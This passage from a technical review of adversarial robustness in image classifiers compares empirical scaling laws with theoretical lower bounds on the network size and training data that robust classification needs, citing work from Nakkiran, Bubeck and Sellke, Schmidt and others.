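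Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated the exponents without the formula. At each level of computation, they found the run with the lowest loss, then fitted one curve to the network sizes of those runs and another to their amounts of data. The last column below converts the exponents into the best use of ten times as much computation.

| Method | Images | a (network) | b (data) | With ten times the computation |
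|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best run at each level | Poor (FID 35.54) | 0.73 | 0.27 | Network 5.4 times larger, 1.9 times the data |
| Best run at each level | Good (FID 1.76) | 0.56 | 0.43 | Network 3.6 times larger, 2.7 times the data |
| Loss formula | Good (FID 1.76) | 0.48 | 0.52 | Network 3.0 times larger, 3.3 times the data |

When the images are poor, adding more of them helps little, so most of the extra computation should go toward enlarging the network. With good images, the network and the dataset should grow at similar rates. Only the first method can show this shift, because in the formula image quality changes the size of the data term but not its exponent.

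The laws implied that the best previous run had used too large a network. That run had trained a WRN-70-16, with 267 million parameters, to 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same amount of computation on a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters and correspondingly more data, and it reached 71.6%. The smaller network also needs less than a third of the computation to classify an image.

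Their most robust network, WRN-94-16, was still very large, with about 366 million parameters. It was trained on 500 million samples and reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images, a record in 2024. The best network size had increased because the compute budget was larger.

According to the formula, a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation, if it trains on enough additional images. Someone who will use a network many times may therefore prefer to train a smaller one for longer.

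This qualifies the claim that adversarial training needs a bigger network. The formula sets no minimum network size for robustness. A larger network reduces one part of the loss, with diminishing returns, and a lack of data can keep the rest high. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the data term was probably larger than the network-size term for the wide networks of 2017 and 2020 that trained on nothing else. However, the formula should not be applied directly to those networks, because they trained on the same images hundreds of times, while the runs used to fit the formula hardly repeated any.

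The scaling study also does not show that adversarial training depends on size more than standard training does, because it fitted no scaling laws for standard training on the same images. The best-known scaling study of ordinary language models, a loose comparison, also found exponents near 0.5 for both network size and data. Robust classifiers trained on good images therefore seem to need a fairly normal balance of network size and data.

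Scaling alone looks like an inefficient way to improve further. The predicted accuracy levels off near 90%, close to the researchers' estimate of how often people classify attacked images correctly. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect images, whereas the 2024 record took a little over 10²¹.

### Fitting the data and generalising from it

Prach and Lampert (2024) reached a similar conclusion about data in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, using a different kind of network. The outputs of their 1-Lipschitz networks can never change by more than the input does. If the score of the correct class leads by a large enough margin, no permitted perturbation can change the answer. The share of images that meet this condition is therefore a guaranteed minimum for robust accuracy.

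Their perturbation limit was also different, capping the perturbation's overall length at 36/255, or 0.14 when pixel values range from 0 to 1. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 out of 255 produces a perturbation about twelve times as long.

In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the similar 100-class CIFAR-100, more training data reliably increased robust accuracy. Prach and Lampert called the amount of data the main factor. They also tested whether their networks were too limited. The networks could fit the training images robustly, and the same designs could generalise well when robustness was not required, but the networks did not learn to be robust on new images. The wide PGD-trained network of 2017 had the same problem.

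Prach and Lampert traced part of the difficulty to faint patterns in the images. When they projected the images onto directions that contain only a tiny share of the variation between images, an ordinary classifier could still recognise the classes well. An attacker can overwrite these patterns, so a robust classifier has to rely on stronger ones and may need many more examples to learn them. They proved that in an artificial problem, a robust classifier can need exponentially more examples than an ordinary one.

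These results weaken the common inference that low robust accuracy on test images is enough, on its own, to show that a network has too little capacity. Accuracy on attacked training images is a better indicator. The results are not conclusive for adversarial training, because 1-Lipschitz networks face constraints that ordinary networks do not.

### Compact robust networks

If much of a large network's capacity is unnecessary, pruning or distillation might produce a small network that is equally robust. Pruning removes weights or filters from a large network, and distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. Both start with a large network, so their success would show that a small network can represent a robust classifier, but not that it can learn one without a large network.

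*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead starts adversarial training with a small network and adds filters in stages. It estimates how fully each block uses its existing dimensions when processing attacked images, then expands the most fully used blocks first. The training objective also includes smoothing to make the network less sensitive to small changes in its weights.

On CIFAR-10, a fixed-size ResNet-18 scored 51.7% under 20-step PGD. The grown network scored 56.9%, with 21% fewer parameters and almost the same amount of arithmetic per image. A second version, grown step by step into an exact ResNet-18, scored 56.5%. The network's final shape therefore explains only about 0.4 points of the 5.2-point improvement.

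Ye and colleagues attributed much of the gain to the order in which the weights became available. They suggested that a network with all its weights from the start may settle early into an inefficient way of fitting the attacked images. The comparison with the ordinary ResNet-18 does not isolate this effect, because the grown networks also used the smoothing method, and similar methods reduce robust overfitting in networks of fixed size. But the version with the unchanged architecture shows that a standard ResNet-18 can score almost five points higher under the same PGD test without more final capacity.

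## Mathematical arguments that robust classifiers must be larger

An experiment can show that a particular network failed to become robust, but not that every network of its size would fail, so since 2019 several groups have looked for proofs. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, separated three possible reasons why robust classifiers are hard to obtain. Two are that learning one may take more data or more computation. The third, and the only one about capacity, is that a robust classifier may have to be more complex than an ordinary one.

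### Tasks with no simple robust classifier

Nakkiran constructed tasks for which the capacity explanation is true, which showed that it is possible. In one task, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of numbers that are also +1 or −1. Each number independently matches the label with 51% probability. The "simple" classifiers are the linear ones, which output the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers.

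With 10,000 numbers, the plain sum averages 200 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 100, so its sign is right about 97.7% of the time. Random noise of up to 0.5 on each number mostly cancels and lowers accuracy only to about 97.3%. An attacker with the same limit can move every number by 0.5 against the label, which shifts the sum by 5,000 and makes the classifier almost always wrong.

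Rounding each input number to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, defends against this attack. Suppose the label is +1 and the input is (1, 1, −1, 1, −1), which sums to 1. The attack subtracts 0.5 from each number, giving (0.5, 0.5, −1.5, 0.5, −1.5). This sums to −1.5, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum gets the wrong answer. A classifier that rounds first recovers the original input. Rounding undoes every change smaller than 1, so this classifier is as accurate under attack as on clean inputs.

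No choice of weights makes a linear classifier both accurate and robust here. To be accurate, it has to combine weak evidence from many numbers, and the attacker can shift all of them. A linear classifier that reads only one number withstands the attack but is right only 51% of the time. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier's error under attack stays above a fixed level, however long the list is, while the rounding classifier's error shrinks exponentially with the length of the list. The main step is to show that such weak evidence cannot reliably produce the margin of more than ε‖w‖₁ that a linear classifier needs to withstand an attack.

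Rounding takes very little capacity, and MNIST networks can use much the same method. Nakkiran therefore gave a second construction with an exponential gap. The input consists of n random bits and one extra number, which is ε if the label is 1 and 0 if the label is 0. The label is a function of the bits that no fast algorithm can predict much better than by guessing. An ordinary classifier reads the extra number and is always right. An attacker can overwrite that number, so a robust classifier has to compute the function from the bits. For a randomly chosen function, this essentially means storing a table of 2ⁿ entries, or about a million for 20 bits.

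Nakkiran acknowledged that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, though a function that is merely too hard for networks of a certain size would also work. The constructions prove that robust classification can require more capacity, but they give no evidence that it does so for photographs.

### Fitting points and fitting balls

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, compared the capacity needed to fit training points with the capacity needed to fit the regions around them. They took n points in d dimensions, any two of them more than 2r apart, and surrounded each with a ball of radius r. A class of functions fits the points if, for every way of assigning one of two labels to each point, it contains a function that labels all the points correctly. To fit them robustly, it must contain a function that also gives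 everything in each ball the same label as its center.

They measured capacity by VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3 because they can separate three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but can't separate any four points in all sixteen. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other.

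Gao and colleagues proved that any class able to fit n such points robustly has a VC dimension of at least about nd/2. Fitting the points alone is possible with a class of four-layer networks whose VC dimension is on the order of n log n. The proof of the lower bound builds a set of nd/2 points that the robust class can label in every way:

1. Place n/2 clusters far apart. Each has d points very close to its centre, one along each coordinate axis.
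2. Give the points any labels. Within each cluster, a flat surface can separate the two labels.
3. Place a ball of radius r on each side of the surface, so that one contains all the cluster's positive points and the other all its negative points. If the points are close enough to the centre, the balls do not overlap.
4. There are now n separate balls. By assumption, the class contains a function that labels all of them correctly, and this function also labels every point correctly.

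For MNIST, which has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, nd/2 is about 23.5 million. This is a lower bound on VC dimension, which in a deep network can grow with the square of the parameter count. The theorem therefore implies only that the number of parameters must be at least on the order of √(nd). Ignoring constants, that is several thousand for MNIST, fewer than the smallest network in the 2017 experiments had.

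The balls in this proof also nearly touch. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, studied how the requirement changes with the radius. They expressed the radius as a fraction ρ of the largest possible one, which is half the distance between the closest points with different labels. The √(nd) bound applies only if ρ is above √(1 − 1/d), which is 99.94% for 784 pixels.

For smaller balls, the capacity required depends on the size of the perturbation. Kim and colleagues proved that some datasets require a fully connected network to have at least ρ² × min(n − 1, d) units in its first hidden layer. With MNIST's dimensions, this means at least 8 units at ρ = 0.1 and 196 at ρ = 0.5. If the perturbation is limited at each pixel rather than by its overall length, some datasets require at least 784 units once ρ exceeds 0.5.

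They also proved that robustness within very small balls requires no extra parameters, apart from logarithmic factors. This holds for ρ up to 1/(5n√d), only about one ten-millionth for MNIST. At the larger radii used in experiments, the number of parameters known to be necessary is still far below the number known to be sufficient.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, reached a much larger figure by requiring a smooth fit. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit change in its input. As with 1-Lipschitz networks, a small constant limits how much an attacker can change the output.

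The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The labels contain random noise with variance σ², and the function fits the training data better than this noise should allow. It must therefore have memorised some of the noise.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any slowly changing function has nearly the same value at almost all inputs. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres have this property in high dimensions.
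- The function has p parameters of limited size and changes smoothly when they change.

If the mean squared training error is below σ² by an amount η, then with high probability

$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the sign ≳ leaves out constants and logarithms.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L and n randomly drawn inputs with random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, the function's output rarely strays more than about L/√d from its average, so it is seldom near +1 at some inputs and near −1 at others. The chance that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). Ignoring logarithms, a class with p parameters contains about exp(p) noticeably different functions. Summing over these functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L².

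A smooth fit, with L close to 1, therefore needs about nd parameters, while n are generally enough to fit the data without that smoothness. For MNIST, nd is 60,000 × 784 = 47,040,000. The bound is close to the best possible, since a sum of n smooth bumps, one centred on each training point, gives a smooth fit with n(d + 1) parameters. The law describes a gradual trade-off between size and smoothness, with no minimum size. A network with a quarter of the parameters can still fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant may have to be twice as large.

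Bubeck and Sellke showed that distillation does not avoid the bound, since it can improve the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network.

#### The comparison with MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke made what they called a "highly speculative" comparison of their law with the MNIST experiments of 2017. Digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 independent pixels could, so they replaced 784 with an effective dimension between 15 and 150. The law then predicts 0.9 to 9 million parameters. By their reading of the 2017 results, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. This is closer to the prediction than to the rule of thumb of one parameter per training image.

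The agreement is weaker than it looks because the jump at 200,000 parameters marks the end of the collapse under ordinary PGD training, which Kim and Wang later avoided in smaller networks. *Fast is better than free* reported about 90% robust accuracy with a network of roughly 160,000 parameters, well below the predicted range. This result does not contradict the theorem, which concerns overall distance and noisy training labels rather than per-pixel changes and test accuracy. But it suggests that the theorem is a poor guide to the size a robust MNIST classifier needs.

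For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model would need at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the networks that researchers were training robustly at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. To get this estimate, they multiplied the dataset's 14 million images by an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the roughly 200,000 input values. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small.

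This estimate depends heavily on its inputs. The 14 million images are the full ImageNet collection, but the robustness experiments used the 1,000-class training set of about 1.3 million. Bubeck and Sellke cited a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, though they explained why the relevant value could be higher. With 1.3 million images and 40 dimensions, the prediction falls to about 52 million parameters, slightly fewer than a ResNet-152 has.

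#### Later versions of the law

The conclusion that smooth fitting takes about d times as many parameters also depends on the assumed distribution. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proved a bound for general distributions under which on the order of n parameters may be enough. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026), however, proved the original bound for less tightly concentrated inputs, with an added condition on capacity. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), other work has extended the law from squared error to common classification losses.

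*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removed the limit on parameter size for two-layer networks with ReLU and similar activations. With m hidden units and n noisy labels, the Lipschitz constant must be at least on the order of √(n/m), apart from a logarithmic factor. The proof relies mainly on the fact that each unit bends the function along its own flat surface, and other units cannot cancel that bend. A smooth function can therefore have only gentle bends, whatever the original weights were. Deeper networks still need the limit, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law.

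### Robustness on new inputs

The results so far concern robustness on training points. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, also studied robustness on new inputs. They showed that if the perturbation is less than a quarter of the distance between the classes, about nd parameters are enough to fit n training points robustly, ignoring logarithmic factors. Robustness on new inputs requires a number of parameters exponential in d in the worst case, even if a linear classifier separates the clean data perfectly.

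If the classes must be at least 0.2 apart in three dimensions, the proof starts with a 5 × 5 grid of points on the plane where the last coordinate is 0.5. Each point gets an arbitrary label, then moves very slightly up if the label is positive and very slightly down if it is negative. An ordinary classifier only has to check whether the last coordinate is above 0.5. But an attacker can set that coordinate to exactly 0.5 for every point, which leaves only the position on the grid to tell them apart, so a robust classifier must store all 25 arbitrary labels.

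In d dimensions, the grid has 5^(d−1) points. A class of networks that can handle every labelling needs a VC dimension at least that large, and its networks need exponentially many parameters. Allowing a small share of errors changes the constants but not the conclusion. With 784 dimensions, Li and colleagues' bound is about 10⁹¹ parameters, again ignoring constants.

No real network is nearly that large, yet trained networks achieve considerable robustness, so natural images cannot be as hard to classify as this grid. One reason may be that images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Li and colleagues proved that if the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, a network size roughly exponential in k is enough, and that in the worst case the size must grow exponentially with k. They cited an estimate that k is about 10 for MNIST. However, with k = 10, d = 784 and classes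 0.2 apart, their lower bound is below 1, so it gives no useful minimum for network size.

A robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proved this with a function that changes gradually from one class to the other, depending on an input's distance to each. Li and colleagues noted that the usual perturbations are often much smaller than the distance between classes in real datasets. They conjectured that low robust test accuracy results from practical networks' limited expressive power, not from poor training algorithms. The existence proof does not show that a moderately sized network can represent such a function, but worst-case lower bounds on network size do not rule it out.

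### A shortage of data

The main rival explanation is that robust learning needs more examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a problem where network size makes no difference. The two classes have Gaussian distributions centred at θ and −θ, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

A numerical example shows why robustness takes more data. It uses 10,000 coordinates, a θ whose entries are each +1 or −1, and a σ of 5. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. The attacker may change each coordinate by 0.5. The table shows the average score in favour of the correct class on a new example.

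| Training examples | Score without attack | Change caused by attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | −20,300 | −10,300 |
| 25 | 10,000 | −5,800 | 4,200 |

The standard deviation of scores across test examples is about 2,500 in the first row and 700 in the second. One training example is therefore enough for almost perfect clean accuracy, but the classifier fails on almost every attacked input. Noise in that example makes the weights much larger than they should be, and the attacker gains from every one of them. Averaging 25 examples removes most of the noise without changing the number of weights, which is 10,000 in both classifiers.

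The theorem covers every learning algorithm and every kind of model. It draws the entries of θ from a standard normal distribution and sets σ to c₁d^(1/4). If the number of training examples is at most

$$n \le c_2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d},$$

then the expected error under attack is at least ½(1 − 1/d), almost as bad as guessing. Here c₁ and c₂ are constants that do not depend on d. With suitable constants, a single example still gives at most 1% error on clean inputs, and about ε²√d examples are enough for a robust linear classifier.

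In the proof, the attacker computes the best estimate of θ from the training data and subtracts it from new positive examples or adds it to new negative ones. The two classes then look identical to anyone who knows only the training data. When there are few training examples, every entry of the estimate is small, so the attack stays within the budget.

Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a problem with inputs of +1 and −1, much like Nakkiran's first task. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that thresholds its inputs needs only one example. Data and model design can therefore substitute for each other. On MNIST, replacing a network's first layer with two fixed thresholding filters reduced its capacity, yet the network needed significantly fewer training images to become robust. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose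 pixels are not mostly black or white.

#### Telling the two shortages apart

An experiment can help distinguish a shortage of data from a shortage of capacity by varying network size and training set size separately and measuring robust accuracy on both training and test images.

| Measurement | Too little data | Too little capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on attacked training images | High | Low |
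| New images, same network size | Robust test accuracy rises | Little change |
| Larger network, same images | Little change in robust test accuracy | Robust accuracy rises on training and test images |
| Very large training set | Training and test accuracy meet at a high level | They meet at a low level |

The last row matters because Li and colleagues' results imply that a network may be large enough to fit a limited set of attacked images but too small to represent a classifier that is robust on all images. Such a network would eventually fail to fit the training images as more were added, but until then its high training accuracy would not rule out a shortage of capacity. Low training accuracy is also ambiguous, but changing the training method at a fixed network size can reveal whether training missed suitable weights.

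By these criteria, the narrow CIFAR-10 network of 2017 lacked capacity or a suitable training method, and the wide one mainly needed more training data. Schmidt and colleagues found signs of a data shortage on SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. As they enlarged the training set, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

A shortage of training data and a shortage of network capacity can have the same cause. In the grid problem of Li and colleagues, the labels are arbitrary, so a learner has to see most of the grid points and a network has to store their labels. Prach and Lampert used a similar device, a coordinate that reveals the label, to prove that for any number of training examples, there are problems on which every learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy. These problems have a perfectly robust classifier, and a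 learner can easily find a perfectly accurate linear one.

### Where the proofs and the experiments differ

Most of the lower bounds concern a worst case. Gao and colleagues required a class of networks to fit every possible labelling, while Kim and colleagues and Li and colleagues each chose especially hard datasets. In real datasets, similar images usually belong to the same class, and a network can exploit this pattern. The bounds show how large a network must be to handle any dataset of a given size, which may be far larger than it needs to be for CIFAR-10.

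The law of robustness does not rely on worst-case inputs, but it assumes that the network memorises noise. Bubeck and Sellke pointed out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large model, and they saw Rice and colleagues' early-stopping results as support for this. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks rely on early stopping or on so much synthetic data that they hardly see any image twice, so the law may apply least to them.

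It does not explain the advantage of depth either. One version of the bound for deep networks weakens as layers are added, which seems to favour depth over width, but Bubeck and Sellke noted that this dependence nearly disappears if the weights are kept within reasonable bounds.

A recent geometric theory bears less directly on network size. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and changed it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They estimated that, for a WRN-28-10 with standard training, the resulting images occupied about 3,060 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. They called this mismatch exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

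A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small change can move the image into it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension, down to about 250 for the most robust. This result describes what a robust network must achieve but gives no minimum number of parameters. The 18 networks also differ in training method and data, so the correlation does not show whether extra capacity helps to lower the regions' dimension.

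Few of these proofs deal with training. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) makes one connection to it, arguing that a network trained to minimise its error first uses simple features that are easy to fit and ignores complex robust ones. This would explain why standard training produces fragile networks, but not how large a network adversarial training needs.

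Gao and colleagues analysed adversarial training itself and proved that in a wide enough network, gradient descent brings the loss on attacked training images close to the best robust loss available near the starting weights. However, the width needed for that loss to be small may be exponential in the input dimension. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, proved that under additional assumptions, ReLU networks can reach a low robust training loss with width and running time polynomial in the dimension.

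Both results show that very wide networks can succeed, but they don't establish that narrower ones must fail. Gao and colleagues' guarantee also covers only the attack used in training, so a network trained against FGSM could satisfy it and still fail under PGD. Extra depth can only worsen their bound, yet it improved robustness on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Neither analysis explains why small MNIST networks collapse under ordinary PGD training.
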